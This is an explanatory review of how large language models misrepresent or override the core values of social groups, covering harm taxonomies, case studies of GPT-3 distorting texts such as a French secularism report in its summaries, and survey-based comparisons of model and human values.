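# How language models misrepresent or override the core values of social groups

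## What cultural representation harm is and where a model's values come from

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses those patterns to generate new text. People ask these models to summarise documents, explain customs and give advice, and the answers often touch on a social group's values and sometimes misrepresent them. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave an official French text on secularism to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI launched in 2020, and described the output as close to an anti-Muslim manifesto.

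Secularism is a core value in French public life, meaning that many French people treat it as central to how they live together. A model can fail to recognise such a value, for example by leaving it out of a summary or by treating a custom as if nothing important depended on it. A model can also override a value that is present in the text or the request by replacing or reversing it. In the French case, GPT-3 overrode secularism by replacing the principle in the source text with hostility to a religion.

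This kind of harm has several names. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) uses "cultural harm" for the damage to a culture when its beliefs, practices, language or identity are misrepresented, marginalised or erased. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists "cultural dispossession" as a risk, which covers the erasure of cultural goods and values, deliberate or not. Both are types of representational harm.

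### Representational and allocative harm

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or fails to portray it. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds jobs, loans, housing or other resources from a group's members. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of 172 works, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) credit the idea of allocative harm in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, who contrasted it with representational harm in 2017. Chien and Danks (2024) give an example in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* of how representational harm can occur without allocative harm. An algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant loses nothing material but may come away with a lower opinion of themselves, and if the label was mistaken, the system has still harmed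 them.

Researchers have spent more effort on allocative harm than on representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate AI systems, counts 198 measures of allocative harm and 104 of representational harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, attribute the imbalance partly to the systems researchers were studying. Programs that predicted loan defaults or reoffending were used to distribute opportunities, and shares of a resource are easy to count. Chatbots mainly produce descriptions and advice, so much of what they do can cause representational harm.

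Much of the vocabulary for representational harm comes from research on image tagging, in which a program attaches words to photographs. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, worked out a taxonomy there, and Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, applied a five-part version of it:

- Denying people the opportunity to self-identify: the system imposes an identity on someone without their consent, as when software assigns a gender from a face.
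- Reifying social groups: the system treats the boundaries of a group as natural and fixed.
- Stereotyping: the system repeats over-generalised beliefs, for instance by tagging female doctors as nurses.
- Erasing: the system does not recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group.
- Demeaning: the system casts a group as lower in status and less worthy of respect.

In their own paper, Katzman and colleagues count only four of these as representational harms. They class the denial of self-identification as a harm to individuals that can cause the other four when it forms a pattern.

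The list does not mention values, but a model's failure to recognise a value fits under erasure. One example of erasure is a tagger that has words for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Similarly, when a model fails to recognise a value, the value is present in the material but the output has no word for it. Erasure in this sense includes leaving a group out altogether (omission) and reducing it to one or two traits (simplification).

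Overriding a value is harder to classify, because it can both erase and demean. Engelmann and Susser describe a form of erasure in which a group's symbols are replaced with those of another, usually dominant, group. A summary that replaces a French idea of religious freedom with an American one fits this description. But the replacement can also be insulting. Katzman and colleagues call it demeaning when a tagger labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", because the label trivialises the tradition. Presenting a constitutional principle as bigotry similarly demeans the people who hold it.

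A remedy for one of these harms can cause another. Katzman and colleagues point out that a developer who deletes the tags for a group's practices, so that nobody can misapply them, also erases the practices. The reverse can happen with values. A developer worried about erasing secularism might train a model to bring it up with every French user, which would stereotype the many French people who dislike how the state applies it.

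Researchers also disagree about what makes a misrepresentation a harm and not just a mistake. Katzman and colleagues count it as a representational harm only if it helps reproduce a harmful social hierarchy, one that casts some groups as inferior. The French case may not qualify. France is a rich and powerful country, and inside France the Muslim minority has less power than the government commission whose text GPT-3 distorted. Under this definition, the distortion is a harm only if it reinforces such a hierarchy, perhaps the dominance of American assumptions in widely used software. The definition in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* has no such condition, so misrepresenting the culture's beliefs is enough.

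Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a way to bring such choices into the open. Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify six things. Applied to a summary that leaves out secularism, they would be:

1. The target, meaning what has gone missing: the principle of secularism.
2. The object of analysis, where it has gone missing: the summary.
3. The base knowledge that the object ought to reflect: the French text.
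4. The background conditions, meaning the social or historical patterns that nobody should want to reproduce.
5. An alternative output that would reproduce those patterns less: a summary that keeps the principle.
6. The de-emphasis, or how the target has lost prominence compared with the alternative.

The critic has to answer the hierarchy question when specifying background conditions. Base knowledge matters just as much for values. A translation cannot erase what the original never contained, so tests built on a source text have a firmer standard than tests that ask open questions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system trained only on English text. Its users may still expect it to answer questions about non-Western traditions recorded in other languages. Whether its failure to do so counts as erasure depends on whether that expectation is fair.

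### Whether the harm is in the text or in the reader

Chien and Danks surveyed the definitions of representational harm then in use and found most of them "behaviorist". Except for the denial of self-identification, the harms listed were things an observer can see, such as derogatory language or discrimination. Chien and Danks argue that these are only symptoms of the harm, which consists of changes in what people believe and feel about a group, including their own.

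Their case study is a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. Nothing in the list is false or insulting. A girl who plays might conclude that she has no future in the sport, ignore the list, or train harder, and the text alone does not show which. The argument is persuasive because the behaviourist definitions rest on an unstated assumption that people accept a skewed picture when they are exposed to it, whereas readers also reason and draw on their own experience. The practical difficulty is that measuring a change of mind takes questionnaires before and after a conversation, and possibly years of follow-up, with users whose background the chatbot's operator often does not know.

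Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to resolve the dispute using a theory from the philosophy of language. Speech act theory, which J. L. Austin set out in 1962, distinguishes the words of an utterance from what the speaker does in uttering them and from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, but the speaker is making a request (the illocutionary act), and as a result someone passes the salt (a perlocutionary effect). On this scheme, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, or behaviours of the system, while harms are effects in the world. Chien and Danks were cataloguing effects and Katzman and colleagues mostly acts, so the two taxonomies conflict less than they appear to.

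The scheme leaves part of the problem unsolved. Corvi and colleagues define representational harm by its effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, and they hold that this effect occurs when the system produces the output. Changes in belief or feeling may come then or later. Researchers can therefore infer harm from text alone, but only by stipulation. A study of outputs still cannot show whether anyone's view of the group has changed.

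Research on culture in language models has focused heavily on outputs. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and reported a conspicuous lack of studies of applications in use in particular cultural settings. Studies of outputs can show that a value disappears from a model's text, but researchers have to study the group's members to show that they are worse off.

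### Reporting, serving and endorsing

Whether a model has got a value wrong also depends on what the user wanted from it. Three tasks are easy to run together.

Reporting means describing a group's values. Engelmann and Susser mention a user who asks a chatbot to explain the rituals of a religious holiday in another country. The obvious standard for reporting is accuracy. Summaries are also reporting, because the reader wants to know what the source says. Serving means helping someone who holds the values. A Muslim patient with diabetes, for example, might ask how to time meals and medicine during Ramadan. A good answer accepts the wish to fast and is frank about the medical risks, but it doesn't have to give an opinion on fasting. Endorsing means stating a view as the model's own, as when a user asks a chatbot whether it thinks freedom matters more than security.

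A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. It might describe the religious reasons for fasting accurately and then advise the patient as though the fast were a diet. Or it might give liberal opinions when asked for its own view and still report conservative ones faithfully. Role-play is especially confusing. If a user tells a model to answer as an elderly farmer in Egypt, the model replies in the first person, but its task is to report accurately how such farmers think. Much of the published evidence concerns the answers a model gives in its own voice, which poorly predict how it will treat someone else's document.

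### How a model comes to express values

The values a model expresses are patterns in its text, such as which considerations it raises, which it leaves out, and what it recommends. Describing them as values does not imply that the model holds them as a person does. These patterns have several sources, which shape the model in a rough order.

The first source of a model's values is the text on which developers train the base model, which only predicts text and has had no training on instructions or preferences. During this stage, the model estimates a probability for every possible next word, given the words before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Repeated over billions of passages, this makes the model more likely to produce common ways of talking about a subject than rare ones.

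GPT-3's training data was lopsided. According to Johnson and colleagues, about 60% of it came from a filtered archive of the web, and 93% of the text was in English, followed by French at 1.8%. At the time, English accounted for roughly 45% of the web and was the first language of about 5% of the world's people. The web was itself a partial sample, since only about half of humanity was online in 2021, with access near 97% in Northern Europe and under 30% in Africa. These figures are old and can't be assumed to hold for current models. Language is also an imperfect guide to values, because people in Lagos and Delhi write in English too.

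Chien and Danks call language models "normative machines" because a view with even a slight majority in the data becomes the output users are most likely to see. The effect is strongest when the program always picks the most likely continuation. If 55% of the relevant passages describe a headscarf ban as an attack on liberty and 45% describe it as a defence of neutrality, such a program gives the first framing every time. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities would roughly preserve the original split.

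Alignment training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which people write or select good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model further on them. These examples teach the model format and tone, but also when to hedge, when to refuse and what a sensible person takes for granted. Johnson and colleagues recount that researchers on PALMS, a 2021 OpenAI project, shifted GPT-3's behaviour with only a small set of texts, chosen to reflect US and international human rights law. The researchers acknowledged that their perspective was US-centred. Of the people who evaluated the outputs, 74% were white and 77% were aged 25 to 44.

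Preference tuning follows. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer fits a scoring function, the reward model, to their choices. In the standard version, if the answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

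This can nearly remove a minority view from a model's output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, an answer that puts individual choice first, and 40% prefer B, which puts family duty first. Suppose also that the model produced the two equally often before tuning. The formula gives A a lead of about 0.41. In the idealised solution, tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model gives A around 98% of the time even though 40% of raters prefer B. Real training does not reach this ideal exactly, and how close it comes has to be measured by experiment.

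The calculation illustrates a warning in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) that careless averaging over different groups can itself produce erasure. It also fits the account in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). That paper traces representational harms first to the base model's data, which contains hostile language and little material from many societies, and then to later training data, which can reduce a group to a one-dimensional portrait.

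Companies give raters written guidelines on what makes an answer helpful or harmful, and some publish broader statements of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Models now do part of the rating themselves by checking answers against written principles. Johnson and colleagues note that when Google tuned its LaMDA model, the stated values came from human rights charters. Even a rule that sounds neutral has to take sides on some things. For example, an instruction to stay balanced on contested questions requires a decision about which questions are contested, and the place of religious dress in state schools seems much more settled to people in Paris than to people in Dallas.

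A finished model's answer does not show which of these stages produced it. The cleanest way to find out is to compare a base model with its tuned version.

### The World Values Survey and the use of countries

Researchers need a record of a group's values to tell whether a model departs from them. They usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys that academic teams have run since 1981. Interviewers question a sample of residents in person or by telephone, and the organisers revise the questionnaire for each new round, or wave, every few years. Johnson and colleagues report that, as of 2022, the survey covered 120 countries with 94.5% of the world's population. The data are free to use.

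Respondents in the survey wave that began in 2017 chose whether freedom or security matters more. In the United States, 69.5% of 2,596 respondents chose freedom and 28.3% chose security. Among 1,813 Australians, 51.2% chose freedom and 46.5% chose security. A researcher can put the same question to a model many times and see which country's distribution its answers most resemble. Engelmann and Susser observe that studies of this type treat the human distribution as the ground truth for how a model ought to represent the group.

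The Australian figures also show that using a country to represent a culture hides disagreement within it. A majority of Australians chose freedom, but a model that attributed that answer to all of them would be wrong about nearly half. Johnson and colleagues accept that national values are a crude measure, but use them for lack of a better worldwide source.

Adilazuarda and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on proxies, most often a geographical region (37 of 90), a language (35) or both (17). The region was often a country, but some papers used smaller areas. In one, the researchers focused on Jakarta because they doubted that Indonesia had a single culture to measure. Caste, which matters a great deal in India, received little attention, and Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to a research agenda that follows Western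 debates about diversity.

They also borrow a distinction from anthropology between thin and thick descriptions. A thin description records from outside what a group believes, while a thick one includes the group's own account of why. Survey percentages are thin, and a questionnaire that has to work in 120 countries will always be poor at capturing values that only make sense locally. For example, Australians use the expression "tall poppies" for people who have risen too far above everyone else and need cutting down. A survey can measure how much inequality Australians will tolerate, but someone who knew only the percentages would still not understand why tall poppies need cutting down.

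## Case reports of texts whose values changed in a model's summary

The French secularism text was one of at least twelve that Johnson and colleagues gave to GPT-3 in 2021. That version of the model no longer exists, but the study is still the fullest collection of cases in which a model changed a text's values while summarising it. The first account was a 2022 preprint. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) re-examined the raw data and rewrote the paper as *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. The two versions disagree in places, sometimes in ways that affect the conclusions.

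### How the tests worked

Between them, the seven authors had lived in or held citizenship of more than ten countries and spoke six languages. Each chose texts from places and languages they knew. They wanted public, often famous texts that clearly expressed a value, preferably one that most Americans did not share according to the World Values Survey.

They used two templates that OpenAI supplied. One added "tl;dr:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which usually precedes a summary online, to the end of the passage. The other asked for an explanation that a second grader (age seven or eight) could follow. They translated the template for texts in languages other than English. According to the preprint, they ran each test three to five times; according to the 2026 version, they ran it six times for English texts and usually ten to twelve times for the rest. After each round, they read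 the outputs together, decided whether the value had changed, and looked for survey figures that might explain the change. They worked from value pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can each be legitimate, so they recorded changes as departures from the source, not as moral errors.

This GPT-3 was close to a pure base model, and the first template worked because text on the web often has a summary after "tl;dr:". A model like this can start with a summary and then drift into something else that tends to follow such a passage online, like a hostile comment.

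### What happened to each text

The preprint mostly printed one striking output per text. The 2026 version added counts for five of them:

| Source text | Runs | Kept the value | Changed or lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms agreement | 6 | 4 | 1 reversed it, 1 blamed the Greens party |
| De Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 | 10, plus 5 incoherent (the subtotals add up to 21) |
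| Stasi commission on secularism | 12 | 1 | 11, to varying degrees |
| UN women's convention | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The firearms text sets out the principles of the gun laws that Australia adopted in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. It treats owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. The reversed output opens with a fair summary, in which the government wants to ban automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and make owners prove a "genuine reason". Then it describes the law as a step towards "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense" and urges Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill. The rules had been in force for 25 years, so there was no bill to vote against. (The preprint shortened the list of banned weapons to "all [guns]", which makes the opening look less accurate than it was.)

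The resemblance to American gun politics is clear. Civilians in the United States own about 120 guns per 100 people, compared with 14 in Australia, and 28.3% of American respondents to the World Values Survey had carried a weapon for security, compared with 4.7% of Australians. But only one output in six showed this resemblance.

In the passage, Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him intelligently and then lets him persuade her. Most of the outputs lost the irony. One replaced the passage with dating advice, in which women find nice men boring and want dangerous ones. Another copied the French passage and added "Ce texte est un appel au viol" (this text is a call to rape).

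The French prompt also had to specify the second grader's gender. The preprint reports vastly different answers for a boy and a girl, but the two outputs in the 2026 version differ by a single negation. With the masculine prompt, GPT-3 copied the passage but changed a woman who freely submits into one who does not, and a one-word slip in copied text is poor evidence of a cultural leaning.

In a 2021 Pride speech, Spain's minister of equality presented the feminist and LGBTI movements as allies. GPT-3's summary attacked a minister who "presents herself as a feminist", and ended by claiming that LGBTI people are not feminists and that their demands are not about equality. Johnson and colleagues connect this to American distrust of the women's movement. But the summary also criticises the minister's government for cutting social rights and the budget for fighting male violence, and for ignoring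 the feminist movement's requests. That sounds more like a quarrel among Spanish feminists, which GPT-3 could have picked up from Spanish web pages.

In remarks on refugees in 2015, Angela Merkel asked Germans to imagine the exhaustion and fear of people in flight, and derived Germany's duties towards them from its constitution. One of GPT-3's outputs was a first-person list that repeated "I am in favor of limiting immigration", first in general, then for humanitarian reasons and then for economic ones. Others kept some sympathy for refugees but added that "we have to decide who comes to us", or recommended treating refugees well so that they would not become dangerous. These outputs override the value in the speech, but many Germans held such positions at the time, and the phrase GPT-3 repeated, "Begrenzung der Zuwanderung" (limiting immigration), appears in the title of Germany's 2004 immigration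 law. The preprint's English translation of the speech omits a "not", so Merkel appears to say that most of her listeners know what it is like to flee. The printed outputs are in German, so this error may not have affected them.

The preprint and the 2026 version contradict each other on the UN convention on discrimination against women. The relevant article gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when. According to the preprint, the outputs leaned towards "pro-life" views on abortion, in line with American opinion. In the 2026 version, seven of the eight outputs preserved the article's value, and none of the printed outputs opposes abortion. One of them, "The right to an abortion is a human right", goes further than the article in support of abortion rights. The preprint's claim about this text therefore has to be dropped.

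The other cases are less well documented. The Philippine constitution calls marriage an inviolable institution, and divorce is illegal there, but the outputs focused on marriage being heterosexual. The preprint doesn't reproduce these outputs, and the 2026 version omits the case. Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet" urged Black Americans to stop trusting parties that took their votes and gave them nothing in return. GPT-3 repeatedly replaced this argument from a Black political tradition with a more common partisan one, the familiar Republican jibe that the Democrats are the party of the Ku Klux Klan. Because the speech is American, a lack of American training material doesn't explain the change.

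GPT-3's summary of a Lithuanian president's speech about Soviet deportations was muddled. One output contained the meaningless phrase "punishments of respect", and another passage described deportation as a legal right of the Lithuanian people. GPT-3 could barely handle Lithuanian, and a model that cannot parse a sentence will lose the values it expresses along with the rest of its meaning.

The preprint also lists texts that kept their values in GPT-3's summaries: a Colombian Indigenous manifesto against neoliberalism, a UNESCO text on AI and the environment, and a speech against sexual violence by Tarana Burke, the American founder of the #MeToo movement. The manifesto is a weak success because GPT-3 mostly repeated it word for word. The UNESCO text requires everyone involved in AI to obey environmental law and reduce AI's carbon footprint. Several of the outputs praise AI as a tool against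 climate change, and only some mention its energy use, so a stricter reader might have counted this text's values as changed.

Johnson and colleagues suggest, based on the UN and UNESCO texts, that models are less likely to distort documents negotiated by many countries, either because the documents have mixed authorship or because their wording is neutral. Two documents are not enough to establish this, especially since the summary of one only loosely preserved its values.

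### The secularism case

The source is a paragraph from the report of the Stasi commission, which the French state set up in 2003 to consider how to apply laïcité, the French principle of secularism. A 1905 law had separated the churches from the state and made religion a private matter. The commission observes that the great majority of French people are attached to laïcité, see it as a value that unites the nation and guarantees individual freedom, and want it defended whenever anything threatens it. The printed paragraph does not mention Islam, veils or religious symbols.

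GPT-3's summary of the English translation described a French government "which is not a democracy" and which fears that Islamism will lead to civil war. In the summary, this government wants to restore "public order" by banning religious symbols in public places. The summary leaves out national unity and individual freedom, and it presents the principle that was supposed to guarantee freedom as a way to take it away.

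This is close to a common American reading of French secularism. Americans tend to understand secularism as the freedom to show one's religion anywhere, including in public institutions, so a state that bans the Muslim veil in schools looks illiberal and even undemocratic to them. The output similarly sets an anxious government against citizens who are "not used to having their voices heard."

Given the French original, GPT-3 wrote, in French, that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France because they want to take its values, and that one must be careful and not let them. The English output had presented the French state as the danger. Both outputs override the value in the source, but only the English one does so in the way an American critic of laïcité would. The French one resembles the rhetoric of the French far right. Johnson and colleagues attribute the drift in general to American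 culture-war thinking and the security politics that followed the September 2001 attacks, but the French output could just as easily have come from a French web page. The preprint includes only the English output, although its phrase "anti-Muslim manifesto" fits the French one better.

The two versions also differ on what the source text values. The preprint lists the value as separating religion from the state by prohibiting religious symbols in public. On that description, the output's sentence about banning symbols reproduces the value, and the distortion lies in the hostility around it. The 2026 version lists the value as civic unity and freedom, which eleven of the twelve outputs lost. The later description fits the printed paragraph much better. Still, the change between two versions by largely the same authors shows how much the judgment of what was distorted depends on the base knowledge,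 Liu and colleagues' term for what the output ought to reflect.

### How much of the change was American

GPT-3 clearly altered the values of several texts. The preprint also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that the altered values often matched dominant opinion in the United States because American and English-language text dominated the training data.

The researchers chose texts that conflicted with majority opinion in the United States, so almost any large change could look like a move towards American opinion. A fairer test would have included texts that conflict with opinion in other countries, such as Japan or Brazil, and checked whether those also moved towards American opinion. The researchers were also the only judges, and they knew the hypothesis.

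They chose the survey figures after seeing the outputs, and the figures often don't show a dominant American view. In the polls they cite, less than half of Americans held each view: 47% put gun rights ahead of gun control, an average of 44.3% distrusted the women's movement, 45.2% wanted employers to favour nationals over immigrants, and 32% thought immigration raised unemployment. For the de Beauvoir output, they point out that 25% of Americans and 8% of the French believe women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. A model that reflected this belief would presumably be less likely to describe a passage as a call to rape.

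The small number of runs also makes it hard to separate cultural effects from other errors. Johnson and colleagues counted a text as altered if at least one output in six English runs, or one in three in another language, changed the value. If a model changed the value in 10% of runs for reasons unrelated to culture, the chance of at least one change in six runs would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, so nearly half of all texts would qualify. If the runs were independent, one reversal in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The secularism result is much stronger, because eleven changes in twelve imply a rate of at least about 60%.

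The authors anticipate the charge of cherry-picking. They compare their method to beachcombing, in which a researcher collects revealing objects from whatever the tide brings in, and argue that a rare distortion matters when millions of people use a model. That is a good reason to report rare outputs, since a reader who gets the pro-gun version of Australian law has a false summary, however unusual it was. But a few selected outputs cannot show which way a model leans overall.

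The training-data explanation is plausible for the firearms text and the English secularism output. The study does not test it, which would require comparing models trained on different data. The study also cannot separate American influence from the influence of English in general, because British newspapers criticise French secularism too.

The study also cannot show that alignment training changes values, because the model had gone through almost none. If anything, the cases show that values can shift without it. OpenAI was adding content filters and updating GPT-3 without documentation during the tests, so the model was not a perfectly clean baseline, and the authors noticed its answers improving from one month to the next.

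### Later cases

According to Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the study's preprint had been cited more than 240 times by March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original tests on a newer model, although the texts and templates are in print and the experiment would be cheap. In later work, Johnson asked Google models survey questions instead.

The closest follow-up, *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025), tested whether summaries of news articles keep their moral language, such as the harsh words of campaigners condemning a climate plan. It used three instruction-tuned models and 60 articles in which human annotators had marked the morally charged words. When the models were simply asked for a summary, they kept five or six of these words on average. Asking them to preserve the moral framing added less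 than one more, while giving them the annotators' list brought the average to about ten. Readers rated the summaries made with the list only slightly better at preserving the framing, at 3.33 on a five-point scale compared with 3.15 for the plain summaries.

The summaries muted a moral judgement, which is a milder fault than reversing one, as GPT-3 sometimes did. The study measured words, not the values of any social group, so it cannot show that newer models have stopped overriding values.

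Anyone repeating the GPT-3 tests would have to account for the prompt's effect on the summaries. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models select different content from the same court case depending on the role named in the request. Human annotators judged fewer than 20% of the criminal-case summaries that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a prosecutor's perspective to be favourable to the defence, compared with all of those it wrote from the defence's perspective. The reader implied by a prompt can therefore slant a summary even when the model has no cultural leaning. The second-grader template may have had a similar effect.

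There are few documented cases involving groups within countries, and most do not start from a source text. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) calls the literature on religious bias in language models "scant and still emerging". *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can invent Quranic verses and confuse weakly attested sayings of the Prophet with strong ones. Such errors would violate the rigour with which Muslims treat revealed texts, but the warning is general and does not report a specific case.

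*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models advise believers, includes a scenario in which a practising Catholic must decide for a father dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first answered within Catholic teaching, ruling out assisted dying, recommending palliative care and suggesting calling a priest. When the user asked it to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer, the model replied that the father's own choice would carry "very great weight". A judge model working from Catholic sources scored the first answer +1 and the whole conversation −1, the two ends of the scale.

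Whether GPT-5.6 Terra overrode a value here is debatable. The user had explicitly asked for a secular answer, and refusing would have overridden the user. Kadous and colleagues count the answer as a failure because they judge advice by the tradition a person professes rather than by what the person asks for under pressure. They also cite a 2026 Catholic case study by Karr and colleagues, in which models reduced distinct theological claims to general perspectives. This failure to recognise a value is closer to what happened to secularism.

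For Indigenous groups, the best-documented example is from Hawaiʻi. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. It reproduces a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook, in which Hawaiians welcome him, tensions grow and the visit ends "tragically" with his death. The answer leaves out that Cook tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians, so it presents Cook's death as the tragedy. The educators also wanted tools that trace the genealogy of a claim, meaning who passed the knowledge on and from whom, because this is central to Hawaiian practice. An answer without sources leaves out that value even when all its facts are right.

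Evidence about other Indigenous peoples and about heritage is broader but less specific. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024), more than 75% of 47 model-written stories that mentioned Native Americans depicted them as historical objects of study. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 1,066 heritage questions to five open models and judged over 65% of the answers misaligned with cultural values. However, they interpret values very broadly. One of their examples is an answer that firmly links the Erlitou archaeological site to China's Xia dynasty, although scholars still disagree about the link. The answer is overconfident about archaeology, which may have little to do with any living group's values.

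## Value surveys answered by models and by people

Johnson and colleagues consulted survey figures only after reading GPT-3's summaries. Most later studies start with a survey and measure which people's answers the model's answers resemble. The human answers used for comparison are set in advance, and anyone can repeat the test, but it shows only how a model answers questionnaires.

An early example is GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the Pew Research Center's international polls, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), the model's answers tended to resemble opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.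 Tao and colleagues (2024) then put ten WVS questions to five GPT models. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which reviews this research, the models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

### How the comparison works

Researchers start by choosing questions that a model can sensibly answer and that people in every country under comparison have answered. That usually excludes questions about the respondent's health or neighbourhood, and it can exclude whole subjects. The WVS data for China, for instance, lack answers to questions about security and political regimes. The meaning of a shared question may also differ between translations. The English questionnaire asks about "casual sex", but the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage.

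The researchers then give the model each item many times, because its answers vary, and usually ask for only a number. In the tests for *LLMs and Cultural Values*, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important in its life and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI needs no leisure. To prevent this, some researchers tell the model to answer as a human being. That makes the task partly role-play, so the answers fall somewhere between endorsing a view and reporting one.

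Next, researchers summarize the model's answers so they can compare them with people's. Some average the answers to each item and list the averages in order, which gives a vector. Others keep the share of answers that went to each option, which gives a distribution. Some avoid most of the repeated questioning by asking the model to state the percentages itself. Researchers then summarize the human answers in the same way and calculate how close the model is to each population.

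Suppose three items ask how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A model rates the actions 7, 2 and 3. People in society A give average ratings of 8, 3 and 4, and people in society B give 2, 7 and 3. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

It runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Researchers often centre the ratings first by subtracting each respondent's own average, which is 4 for the model, 5 for A and 4 for B:

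| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Cosine similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, centred | 3 | −2 | −1 | |
| Society A, centred | 3 | −2 | −1 | 14/14 = 1 |
| Society B, centred | −2 | 3 | −1 | −11/14 ≈ −0.79 |

The model matches A perfectly, even though A's ratings were a point higher on every item, because centring removes that difference. Researchers usually centre ratings because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. But if people in A really are more permissive about all three actions, the centred ratings won't show it. A model that rated the actions 3, 1 and 2 would also match a society that rated them 10, 8 and 9, even though the model condemns everything that the society accepts.

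Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a population chooses option 1 on a four-option question and half chooses option 3, while a model always chooses option 2. The averages are identical, but nobody in the population gave the model's answer. The Wasserstein distance picks this up, because it measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here every answer has to move one step, so the distance is 1. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, convert the distance W into an alignment score for each question with N options:

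alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

In the example, this gives 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. They then average the scores over all questions.

Other studies use the Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compare the share of answers each option received and ignore the order of the options. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that earlier work treated the questions as independent. A model could therefore match a society's answers to each question but combine them in ways that hardly anyone there does.

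### Chinese and American models

In December 2025, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues) tested whether Chinese models answer more like Chinese people, as they should if a model's values came mainly from the country where it was built. It used ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten from American companies.

The researchers used two sets of survey items. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2), has 36 statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. One statement about loyalty is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The second was 19 items from the World Values Survey (WVS), in which respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions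 such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are.

Haslett and colleagues gave each model both questionnaires in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the model it was Chinese, told it it was American, or did not mention nationality. Each model answered 20 times in each of these six conditions. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the MFQ-2, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the WVS. The researchers standardised the ratings within each person and each model, which has the same effect on cosine similarity as the centring above, and compared every person with every model.

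All the models that could be compared were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, a model's similarity to a Chinese respondent was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American one. This gap varied little with the model's origin: it was roughly 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones, an interaction effect of only 0.03. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's origin made no detectable difference to it.

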